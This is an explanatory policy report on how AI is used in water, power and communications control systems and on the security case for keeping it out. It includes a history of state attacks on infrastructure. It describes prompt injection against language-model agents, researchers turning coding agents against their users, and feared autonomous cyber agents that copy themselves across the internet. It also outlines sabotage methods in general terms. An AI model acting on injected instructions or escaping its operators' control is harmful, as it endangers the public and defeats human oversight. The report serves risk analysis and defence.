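# Hacking of AI systems in critical infrastructure and weapons, and the security case for keeping AI out

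## What do AI systems control in power, water and communications?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or stop essential services, such as power grids, water works and communications networks. Computers have run much of this equipment for decades. Some of the companies and public bodies that own it are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), and armed forces are adding it to weapons and command systems. The worry is that a hostile state could take over one of these AI systems, or misuse one that still works as designed, to cut off power or contaminate a water supply remotely. One response is to keep AI out of critical infrastructure and weapons altogether. Whether the risk justifies that depends first on what the AI is connected to. A program that drafts maintenance reports and a program that sets a city's chlorine dose both count as "AI in the water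 sector", but a hacker would gain very different things from each.

### From a sensor to a pump and back

A water works adds chlorine to kill germs, but it must not add too much. A probe in the pipe measures how much chlorine remains in the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. It also sends the reading to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers. If an operator thinks the dose is too low, they enter a higher set point, which SCADA sends to the PLC, and the PLC speeds up the pump.

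Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT). Information technology (IT) handles office work such as e-mail and billing. The two are usually mapped with the Purdue model, which arranges them in layers from physical equipment up to head-office systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, gives examples of AI at each layer.

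| Purdue level | In the water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine probe, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screen for one treatment line | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
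| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, management | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of OT data for threats |

Predictive models are concentrated near the equipment, in levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are mostly used in the business networks, sometimes on data that the utility has exported from the plant. CISA mixed established uses with potential ones, so the table shows where AI can be used but not how often it is. In most of the entries, models monitor or advise, and they take part in control only at level 1.

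### Rules, forecasts, controllers and agents

The oldest kind of automation follows fixed rules. An engineer might program the PLC to set the chlorine pump's output by multiplying the water flow by the target dose. At 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and 2 grams per cubic metre, the pump should deliver 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. The same inputs will give the same result in ten years, and anyone who can read the program can check it. CISA and its partners count this as AI in a broad sense, though they wrote their guidance mainly for systems that learn from data.

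A predictive model learns a rule from past records, for example to estimate tomorrow's water demand or recognise the vibration of a worn bearing. It does not operate equipment by itself. The rule is hard to inspect because nobody wrote it down, and the model can lose accuracy when the plant or the river changes, which engineers call drift.

A forecasting model becomes a learned controller when its output is connected to the equipment, and its mathematics need not change. K-water, South Korea's public water company, runs treatment plants this way with ordinary forecasting methods. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists methods including random forests, which average many decision trees, and nearest-neighbour matching, which looks up similar past cases.

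An AI agent, usually built on an LLM, plans and takes actions through software tools. It may query a database, run a simulation and choose its next step based on the result. An agent can do whatever its tools allow, whereas a dosing model can only output a number. Because an agent also reads text, its possible inputs are much harder to list in advance.

### How far the AI may act

Losing control of a simple decision tree that runs a valve can be more dangerous than losing control of an elaborate agent that only writes memos. AI systems therefore need to be classified by level of integration as well as by type. The four levels below are a working scheme, not an industry standard.

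1. Advice only: the system informs or recommends, and people carry out any action themselves.
2. Action after human approval: the system prepares a command, which goes out once a person accepts it.
3. Control within separately enforced limits: the system sends commands by itself, but other equipment, which it cannot alter, blocks any value outside a fixed range.
4. Full control: the system sends commands by itself and no separate safeguard stands between it and the equipment.

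AI systems that advise operators are easy to find. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, cites GridOptions, at the transmission company TenneT, as an AI tool already used in a control room. Wind and solar power make flows on the grid harder to predict and overloaded lines more common. GridOptions supports the operators, who still make the decisions.

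The nearest example of AI acting after human approval is Raphson, a planning assistant built by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026). An engineer states an objective, Raphson drafts a scope of work for approval, and a group of agents then runs the simulations and writes the report. The agents do not control grid equipment, so a bad answer affects the grid only if engineers later act on it. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reported in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that the energy sector was considering real-time control with humans in the loop. It is unclear whether any utility has since put that into routine use.

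K-water's plant at Hwaseong is the best-documented case of an AI system controlling equipment. According to Shin, its models use live plant data to compute settings for all eight treatment processes every one to five minutes, including how far the inlet valves open, the dose of coagulant (which clumps dirt together so that it settles) and the chlorine injection rate. For chemical dosing, the system sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity. It then applies a model suited to the conditions, with separate models for heavy rain and algae, and doses automatically. Operators used to set doses from laboratory tests and a reference table, and took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

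K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the same loop, from sensor to SCADA to AI to pump. These are the operator's own claims, but outsiders have visited the plant. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), which describes a visit by Asian waterworks officials in October 2024, records 25 employees and notes that "human involvement is minimal" in the injection rates. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) also toured the plant and reported that AI runs the valves, the dosing and the filtration. Visitors see what their hosts show them, but it would be odd for K-water to stage a control system that it has also proposed as an international standard.

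It is unclear whether the AI has full control of the chlorine dose or works within separately enforced limits, because neither Shin nor K-water describes a separate device that caps the dose. One may well exist, since engineers presenting a new AI system have little reason to discuss the older safety relay behind it. This matters because a hard cap would limit the chlorine even if an attacker controlled the model. The AI's level of control may also vary within a single plant. K-water says its energy management system "suggests" operating plans, but also lists pump control among its functions.

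### Adoption in 2026

Power companies have long used machine learning, mainly for forecasting. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry*, interviewed two American utilities. One had used machine learning for decades and the other since 2018, and both had recently introduced generative AI across the organisation to answer questions about plant documents and speed up staff work. Several large utilities also use AI to check pictures of poles and insulators for cracks and decay; PG&E, in California, carried out more than 300,000 such inspections in 2024. None of these systems operates circuit breakers. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia also report about 40% "AI penetration" in maintenance and grid planning, but that figure comes from their analysis of research publications and appears to be a share of papers rather than of utilities.

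Grid operators describe AI control as something for the future. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents better dispatch and real-time control as potential gains. The association of European transmission operators, ENTSO-E (2025), asked for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators "rather than displacing oversight".

Language models have nonetheless moved closer to the control room. In October 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. By March 2026 EPRI was demonstrating aLLarMa, an LLM tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and had just begun suggesting basic actions. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar alarm assistant, from an American national laboratory, that runs on the utility's own premises. Eurelectric's *Enline*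 (2026) features a vendor's agent that starts grid-analysis programs itself and briefs operators on the results. The first two are research tools, the account of the third comes from its vendor, and all three assist operators. Jennifer Ewbank, a former senior CIA official, goes further in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, writing that AI systems are already managing energy distribution. She names no utility that does this, so her claim is hard to assess.

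American water utilities had made little use of AI by 2023. Of 49 large ones surveyed for *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* that year, 12 had used AI in some form, and those uses were experimental, manual or partial. More recent surveys show more interest than use. In one by AWWA, 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI, while 49% had no policy to govern its use. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of 100 professionals, found AI adoption in asset management "almost nonexistent". *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, from the equipment maker Xylem, cites a count of 107 utility-led projects worldwide in 2025. Xylem sells to these utilities, and the count could include chatbots as well as dosing systems.

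South Korea is well ahead of this. Shin reports that K-water's system has spread to 43 plants. Busan Metropolitan City plans to have a rebuilt plant of its own running autonomously by 2029.

There is little evidence about what AI controls in telecommunications. Crichton and colleagues had communications companies at their workshop but listed AI uses only for finance, water and energy. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes communications among the sectors where operators increasingly deploy general-purpose AI, but that does not show what the AI controls. Findings about water or power cannot safely be applied to phone networks.

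The documented uses of AI in power are nearly all advice, and control appears on a large scale at one Korean water company. No one can say what percentage of use is advice and what percentage is control. Crichton and colleagues judged the depth of adoption unknown across thousands of organisations, and some AI arrives without anybody deciding to adopt it, so a utility may have AI in its plant without knowing. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory study by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, describes three routes into a power company: it builds a model, buys a product with a model inside, or installs a device, such as a smart meter, that carries one. CISA warns that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it to work. Staff also consult public chatbots about faults without telling anyone, which Thapa and colleagues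 call shadow AI.

### One overdose, three causes

This report distinguishes three kinds of failure. Compromise means that an attacker changes what an AI system does by tampering with its inputs, model, software or credentials. Repurposing means that an attacker gains access to a working AI system by purchase, theft or deception and uses it for hostile ends. Malfunction means that a system fails without an attacker. HSToday reports that the US Department of Homeland Security uses much the same categories: attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and failures of design or implementation.

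Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks and the pump delivers too much. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government gives the size of the Hwaseong plant as 260,000 cubic metres a day. At a plant that size, each excess milligram per litre adds 260 kilograms of chlorine a day.

An intruder might compromise the system by falsifying the readings sent to the model, so that the water appears to contain too little chlorine. The model would then raise the dose, as its designers intended for such a reading. Tampering with the training data a year earlier is also a compromise, and could cause the same overdose.

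Repurposing can take two forms. In the first, a water plant has an AI agent that changes set points when an operator asks, and an intruder steals an operator's password and makes the request. The agent is unaltered and carries out a normal request, but from the wrong person. In the second, the intruder rents a commercial AI model and uses it to find a way into the plant's programmable logic controller. This attack is possible even if the plant has no AI, so a rule keeping AI out of the plant would not stop it.

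An AI dosing system can malfunction without being attacked. It can raise the dose because a storm brings in water unlike anything in its training records, or because a deposit on the probe makes the probe read low.

Using a stolen password to alter the model is compromise, while using it to give an unaltered model orders is repurposing. Prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document steer a language model that reads it, counts as compromise because the attacker tampers with the input and never takes the user's place. An intruder who goes straight to the PLC and raises the set point by hand, with neither side using AI, has carried out an ordinary attack on automation, which was possible long before these AI systems existed.

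Operators in the control room can have trouble telling an attack from a malfunction. Whether an intruder has falsified the reading or the probe is fouled, the screen shows a low chlorine level while the water contains too much. A hand-held test at the tap reveals the overdose in either case, but not its cause. Cleaning the probe fixes the malfunction, but an intruder who is still in the network can falsify the clean probe's readings too.

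## What is the argument for keeping AI out of critical systems?

The argument for keeping AI out is mainly about attackers, so it turns on compromise and repurposing more than on malfunction. A utility can plan for fouled probes, because its engineers know roughly how often probes foul. It cannot plan for a foreign intelligence service in the same way. Writers put the argument in different ways, but a complete version needs five premises:

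1. Hostile states want access to critical systems and can get it.
2. Attackers can subvert AI systems in ways that ordinary security measures do not close off.
3. A subverted AI system can do harm beyond what an attacker could do by hacking the older automation.
4. Safeguards such as human approval, fixed limits and isolation do not remove enough of that extra harm.
5. The benefits that a utility or an army gives up by going without AI are smaller than the harm that remains.

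The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. For example, if an intruder could do just as much damage by raising a set point on the PLC, removing the AI would protect nobody. If a cheap relay could cap the chlorine dose regardless of the model's output, it would make more sense to install the relay and keep the model.

Hostile intent is the least disputed part of the argument. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that Russia, China and Iran have both the intent and the capability to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. It is less clear what that intent leads to, since a state can hold access to a power grid for years and have good reasons never to use it. Lewis, in *Rethinking Cybersecurity*, argues that cyberattacks follow national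 policies of coercion and crime, and that they pose no existential risk.

The claim about subversion is strongest for large language models. An LLM receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel and can confuse the two. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that resisting these attacks will require fundamental advances in AI science. Vendors can block a particular prompt injection once someone discovers it, but the underlying confusion remains. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" in one passage and admit in another that nobody knows whether an immune LLM is possible. The second claim is safer, and it is enough for the argument because utilities have to decide whether to use LLMs before anyone finds out.

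An intruder cannot hide an instruction in an acidity reading sent to K-water's dosing models. They can falsify the reading, but that would also cause errors in a PLC that follows a fixed rule. The worry about these models is instead that nobody can inspect them properly. *A Rubicon*, an essay by the security researcher Daniel Geer, holds that people must never trust a machine-learned algorithm unless they can usefully examine, on demand, why it made a decision. A single decision tree might pass that test, but an average of several hundred trees would be hard to examine in this way.

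Geer also argues that software mechanisms almost always share a way of failing, while manual ones almost never do, which is a reason to expect extra harm. If one supplier's model ran the dosing at forty waterworks, one flaw could affect all forty, in what engineers call a common-mode failure. But forty waterworks that bought the same PLC already share its flaws. AI makes this problem worse only where it replaces something more varied, such as forty sets of operators with their own habits.

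There is more disagreement about safeguards and benefits. FDD proposes identifying the worst thing an agent could do and then designing the system so that it can't happen. If engineers can do this reliably, the fourth premise is false. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) acknowledges that an organisation that limits a system's role to contain the risk misses chances to automate work and improve efficiency. Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reports that AI is also expanding what defenders can do, so some of the missed benefits may be in security itself.

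### A blanket ban, a moratorium and a catastrophe rule

People can use these premises to argue for restrictions that vary widely in strictness. A blanket ban would keep all AI out of critical systems, even models that forecast pump repairs. A moratorium would keep AI from controlling equipment until someone showed that it was secure. A catastrophe rule would keep AI out of any system whose worst outcome is catastrophic, however good its security looked, but would not restrict AI in other systems.

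A blanket ban is the hardest position to defend, because the argument's premises would have to hold for even the most harmless uses of AI. For example, an attacker who corrupts a utility's forecast of bearing wear may do no more than ruin a bearing. Several writers want less dependence on AI or on digital technology in general, but the best-developed proposals do not go as far as a blanket ban.

The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, comes closest to calling for a moratorium. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, and her colleague Boyan Milanov turned coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their own users. In their report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates to 8 July, they advise organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. They write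 that governments must reconsider such deployments "until these risks can be fully accounted for". They doubt that this will happen with current designs because they believe the flaw lies in how the models work, so their advice amounts to a moratorium with no expected end.

Their advice is narrower than a general moratorium because it covers only agents, not the models that set the chlorine dose at Hwaseong. But it is also wider, because it covers some agents that only give advice. The AI Now Institute recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and whose output informs safety-critical decisions. That would rule out an agent that read outside contractors' repair reports and told a grid operator which alarm to handle first, even if it never operated a circuit breaker. Khlaaf and Milanov think requiring the operator's approval would not make such an agent acceptable, because people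 working under time pressure tend to trust the machine or tire of checking its requests.

The experiment used agents that inspect software, so it does not show how often an attack on a power company's agent would succeed. The advice depends on the broader claim that language models cannot separate data from instructions. In a separate opinion piece, the AI Now Institute warns that leaders who "barrel ahead" with AI across critical infrastructure risk undermining national security. That warning applies to AI in general, but it is about haste and does not amount to a ban.

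Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made a related case about digital technology as a whole before today's language models existed. His *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) recommends deliberately doing without some of it. FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014) quotes his "strategy of abnegation", under which critical systems should have digital capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". His example was the office printer, which needs to print but often also scans, faxes and communicates with other devices online, and each extra function gives an intruder another way in.

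The report's executive summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, suggests stripping systems down, giving people and non-digital equipment a role in them, providing different kinds of backup, and designing systems to lose functions gradually when damaged. Danzig would take these steps only for key systems, meaning those whose weakness could leave the United States unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security, or unable to act on one. He would leave noncritical systems unregulated. His position is therefore nearest to a catastrophe rule, though he asks what a system needs rather than whether it contains AI.

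Danzig's test gives mixed results for AI. Operators at Hwaseong used to set the chemical doses themselves, so the plant could produce safe water without a learned controller. On a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, however, a forecasting model may be part of the core mission. Danzig also doesn't seem to want AI kept out of government. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discusses how slow adaptation has left the national security establishment unprepared for AI.

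Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about attackers using AI. They define a MAICA as an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations with no human help. They fear that a state could lose control of one that copies itself across the internet and attacks power, water and fuel supplies. A plant that contains no AI would be just as exposed. They propose what they call analogue resilience: networks divided so that an intruder in one system cannot reach the next, local controls that people can work by hand, paper or other non-digital records, and manual signalling.

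Dubber and Lazar say they are not calling for a wholesale return to manual operation, and they want machine-learning systems inside critical infrastructure to detect intruders. So they support none of the three prohibitions for infrastructure, but their proposal is relevant to all of them, because a utility that can still run by hand loses less when its AI fails. They also mention the clearest existing support for a catastrophe rule, which is that public statements by nuclear-armed states indicate a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch authority.

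### How likely would an attack have to be?

The comparison between benefit and harm can be written as a break-even rule. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of integrating the AI, *Δp* the yearly probability of a successful attack that the AI adds, and *L* the loss from such an attack. Integration pays only if

*B* > *Δp* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI saves a water company 2 million dollars a year, and that a successful attack through it would cost 5 billion dollars in deaths, illness and repairs. The AI breaks even if it adds 0.0004 (2 million divided by 5 billion), or one chance in 2,500, to the yearly probability of such an attack. If it adds 0.001, the expected loss is 5 million dollars a year and the company should leave it out. If it adds 0.0001, the expected loss is half a million dollars a year and the AI is worth having.

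The rule counts only the probability that the AI adds. If intruders already had a 0.0010 chance of poisoning the water through the PLC, and the AI raises it to 0.0013, then *Δp* is 0.0003 and the AI passes. A model that detects intruders might lower the total probability. The short rule assumes that the AI doesn't change the size of the loss. If the AI could turn an attack on one plant into an attack on forty, the company would have to compare the total expected loss with and without it.

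The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would pay only 100 million of the 5 billion dollars, its own break-even probability rises fiftyfold to 0.02. It could then adopt a system that benefits its owners but is terrible for its customers. Brookings' *Bound to Fail* objects more broadly to leaving such decisions to risk management, arguing that private owners have every business reason to argue away a risk that always remains hypothetical.

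Nobody knows *Δp* precisely enough for this calculation. Engineers can estimate how often pumps will fail by counting past failures, because pumps fail at much the same rate from year to year. The National Academies describe cyber risk as "non-stochastic", meaning that it does not behave like the random risks for which insurers keep tables. An attacker with access to a waterworks may do nothing for ten years and then act in the week a war begins, so ten years without an attack is little evidence that no attacker has access.

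Even if attacks did arrive at random, the record would be too short. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, by a statistical rule of thumb. Showing that the rate was below 0.0004 a year would therefore require about 7,500 plant-years without a successful attack, which K-water's 43 plants would take about 174 years to accumulate. The plants are also not independent if they share software, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it at all of them on the same day.

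The National Academies add that risk assessments can miss hidden correlations, such as a common component deep in the supply chain, and that they depend on secret knowledge about what attackers can do. The Carnegie Endowment finds that models of cyber risk across whole economies are still too crude to support confident conclusions. Geer argues for caution on mathematical grounds, because when rare, extreme events cause most of the total loss, anyone who is uncertain about the extremes is also uncertain about the average, no matter how many ordinary years they have on record.

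If Lewis is right that attacks follow national policy, an analyst can at least break the probability into parts. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a war with a capable enemy, a 10% chance that this enemy would attack through the waterworks' AI, and a 20% chance that the attack would work. The product is 0.0004, exactly the break-even figure. Doubling any one of these estimates would rule the AI out, and no one could credibly claim to know that the chance of the enemy attacking through the AI is 10% rather than 20%.

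The loss is easier to control than the probability, because engineers can test a device that limits the worst dose but cannot test a foreign government's intentions. If a separate device of this kind ensured that an attack could cost no more than 50 million dollars, the break-even probability would rise to 0.04, or one in 25 years. This is the best reason to prefer a catastrophe rule to a blanket ban. A rough guess at the probability may be good enough when a separate limit bounds the harm, but without any limit, no available evidence could show that the probability was low enough. The catastrophe must be one that an attacker could plausibly cause, since anyone free to assume any loss could use the rule to forbid anything.

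### Would the argument forbid all software?

Hackers can attack PLCs, SCADA and billing systems too. Hostile states want to get into them, and no safeguard on them is perfect. An argument for banning AI on these grounds seems to apply to computers as well, and almost nobody wants to run a modern power grid without them.

Danzig and Geer accept part of this objection. Danzig would remove any digital function that a key system does not need, with or without AI. Geer praises a US Senate bill, S.79, for addressing the need to operate the most critical infrastructure by "analog, disconnected means". Both already favor the policy that the objection describes, though Danzig at least would apply it only to key systems.

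Someone who wants to restrict AI but keep PLCs has to show a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is predictability. FDD points out that existing US security standards assume deterministic software, which only executes predefined instructions, as a PLC's program does. An AI agent, by contrast, decides which actions to take. FDD nevertheless believes that updated versions of the same standards can make agents secure, and says its recommendations "are not a call to slow adoption". The difference in predictability is also smaller than it looks, because the security of conventional software is hard to predict too. According to the National Academies, few reliable ways exist to predict the security of any digital system, and many web services contain so many open-source parts that assessing them all is practically impossible.

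A better reply is that taking computers out of the grid would cause enormous harm, whereas most documented uses of AI in power companies are still advisory, and the companies could give them up fairly easily. The same risk can therefore justify declining a new system but not removing an old one. Geer warns that once people depend on an algorithm they cannot question, going back will be hard, if it is possible at all. This reply therefore gets weaker with every year of adoption. It also gives little reason to exclude a small model with a capped output, which may be easier to check than the SCADA software around it. The objection defeats a blanket ban, but much of the case against agents remains.

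### People can be bribed and deceived

A human operator who replaces an AI system can also be subverted. According to The Cipher Brief, attackers have the advantage partly because people "can be tricked or grow disgruntled". In a briefing, Danzig (2015) included insiders, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and badly managed passwords among the human risks. Schneier and Raghavan describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. A similar caller might persuade a water-plant operator to raise a chlorine dose.

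Schneier and Raghavan still consider people much harder to fool than language models. A worker has instincts about risk, knows who usually asks for what, and has procedures for referring odd requests to a manager. People also have what the two call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong. Language models lack this reflex, but Schneier and Raghavan regard this as an engineering deficiency, which suggests that developers could fix it. Their comparison is a judgement based on examples, and they did not test operators and models on the same deceptions.

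An attack on an AI model can reach more plants than an attack on a human operator, even if the operator is easier to fool. A spy who bribes an operator gains one person at one plant, for as long as that person stays on shift and keeps quiet. An attacker who finds wording that misleads a commercial model may be able to use it wherever utilities have installed that model in a similar way. The attacker can also rent the model and practise in private, whereas an operator who refuses a bribe may call the police. Geer's point about manual mechanisms also applies to operators, since forty of them are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night.

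Replacing operators with AI leaves fewer people for a spy to bribe, but a plant that adopts AI usually keeps some staff, who can still change settings or give away passwords. At Hwaseong, an attacker could target the software as well as any of the 25 employees.

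## Which states attack infrastructure, and how far have they got?

Russia has cut off electricity in Ukraine more than once by hacking into the grid. US intelligence agencies suspect Iran of a wave of attacks on American water systems in 2026. Chinese hackers have entered American power, water and telephone networks, but there is no public evidence that they have switched anything off. Western governments hack infrastructure too. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, the first malware known to have destroyed industrial machines.

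The last column of the table is often the least certain, because attackers work through hijacked computers in other countries and the agencies that trace them seldom publish their evidence.

| Attack | Target | Effect | Who did it, and how sure this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Destroyed centrifuges | United States and Israel; widely accepted, never officially admitted |
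| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional power distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for hours | Russian military intelligence; US indictment in 2020 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Same unit, same indictment |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant | Plant shut down, nobody hurt | Russian state research institute; US sanctions in 2020 |
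| Volt Typhoon, public since 2023 | US power, water, transport and communications | No known disruption | Chinese state, according to the US and its allies; China denies it |
| Salt Typhoon, public since 2024 | Telephone and internet companies | Theft of call records and messages | Chinese state, according to the US and its allies; China denies it |
| Poland, December 2025 | Wind farms, solar sites, a heat and power plant | Damaged equipment, no blackout | Groups linked to Russia; analysts disagree about which |
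| US water systems, July 2026 | Over 30 systems in Minnesota, others elsewhere | Short outages, lost pressure, some flooding | Probably Iran; not confirmed |

### Broken centrifuges and open breakers

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until they failed, while replaying recordings of normal readings so that the operators saw nothing unusual. Its makers designed it for the equipment there, and it spread to many computers elsewhere without altering their controllers.

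In Ukraine in 2015, intruders spent months inside power companies' office networks, stole passwords, and then used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers. They also wrecked the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and the power was back within hours, though the companies had to run some substations manually for months. A year later, the attackers used malware that could send commands to substation equipment by itself, and engineers again restored power by hand. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) points out that Russia did all this years before its full-scale invasion.

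The Triton attackers seem to have come closer to killing people than anyone else on this list. They targeted a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. With that system disabled, a later fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. But the intruders made a mistake, the safety controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation exposed the malware.

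The Polish attack hit roughly 30 wind farms at once, along with solar installations and a heat and power plant, according to longform.social, which relays findings from Dragos, an American firm that investigates attacks on industrial equipment. Dragos considers it the first major coordinated cyberattack on small, scattered power sources. It blames a group it calls Electrum, which also attacked eight Ukrainian internet providers in 2025, according to SecurityBrief. Researchers usually identify Electrum with a unit of Russian military intelligence, but Poland's national incident team pointed to a different Russian group. The evidence therefore points more clearly to Russia than to any one Russian agency.

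### Access kept for a later war

Pre-positioning means gaining lasting access to a network in peacetime for use in a later conflict. It is hard to tell apart from spying, because in both cases the intruder looks around and breaks nothing. The best clue is the target. A water company holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, which is largely why US agencies concluded that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage. In 2024 they reported that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The group relies on administrative tools already on the network, so it leaves little malware to find. McLaughlin says China might use this access in a conflict such as an invasion of Taiwan.

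Salt Typhoon looks more like ordinary espionage. Telephone companies hold records of who calls whom, which are useful to spies. An intruder deep inside a telephone network might also be able to disrupt it, but nobody has published evidence that Salt Typhoon planned to.

Russian hackers appear to be preparing in the United States as well. Dragos describes a group called Kamacite, which gains access that Electrum can later use. SecurityBrief reports that between March and July 2025 Kamacite scanned American industrial devices, covering "entire control loops". In the water works described earlier, the chlorine probe, the PLC and the dosing pump form one such loop. Hackers who wanted only to steal files would have little reason to learn how those devices work together.

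### Minnesota and the 2026 water attacks

On Monday 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Hackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). Workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running throughout, with no effect on water levels or quality. The state counted over 30 affected systems, but "affected" meant only that investigators had confirmed malicious activity, and many of those communities may never have noticed anything.

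Three days later the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of incidents at water utilities in at least seven states, all involving internet-connected controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The intruders had locked operators out by changing the controllers' addresses and passwords. The Hacker News (2026) reports that some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and that at least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites. The altered programs may be the most worrying detail, because a controller can keep running a bad program after its owner regains access. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gives a higher count of states, from unnamed sources.

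Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall another time when attackers had affected operations at so many targets at once. But the methods were crude. The attackers seem to have looked for controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, including some that still had their factory passwords.

Iran is the leading suspect in the Minnesota attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence officials thought Iran was likely responsible but that their agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's own incompetence. Schneier (2026), in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, ridicules the president's explanation but calls the attribution preliminary. By mid-August neither the Iranian government nor the hacker groups linked to it had claimed responsibility.

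The case for blaming Iran for the summer's attacks rests mostly on its record. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran defaced controllers at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that used some components from Israel. Since at least March 2026, federal agencies have tracked a group they believe to be Iranian as it attacked controllers in American water, energy and government facilities. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the group connected with the manufacturers' own configuration software and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats the summer's attacks as Iranian and as months in the making. Iran is the best available explanation, but the US government has not published proof.

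Britain may have had a related attack. The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at about the same time. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply, and it is still unclear what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*).

### Why access is not enough

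Sending a command to an exposed controller is easy, but knowing which command will do damage is much harder. Suppose an intruder at a water works doubles the number that sets the speed of the chlorine pump. The PLC recalculates that number many times a minute from the flow and the set point, so the change may be overwritten before the pump responds. An intruder who raises the set point instead may trigger an alarm or hit a limit that an engineer set.

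Help Net Security argues that a lack of knowledge about industrial processes has limited sabotage more than a lack of access has. It bases this on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder set valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. Investigators blamed a group that works for the Iranian state. The intruder needed very little computer skill but had to understand refrigeration.

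The only working component of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is the one that spreads it on USB sticks. A mistake in the code that checks for the right target makes the malware delete itself. The part meant to raise the chlorine dose only adds text to a file, and much of the code for communicating with controllers is unfinished.

The sabotage program fast16, whose main parts date from 2005, shows how well a capable state can understand its target. It corrupted engineering simulations, and one trigger was a simulated metal density that uranium or plutonium reaches just before a nuclear explosion. Its developers evidently understood weapon design well enough to corrupt only the calculations that mattered.

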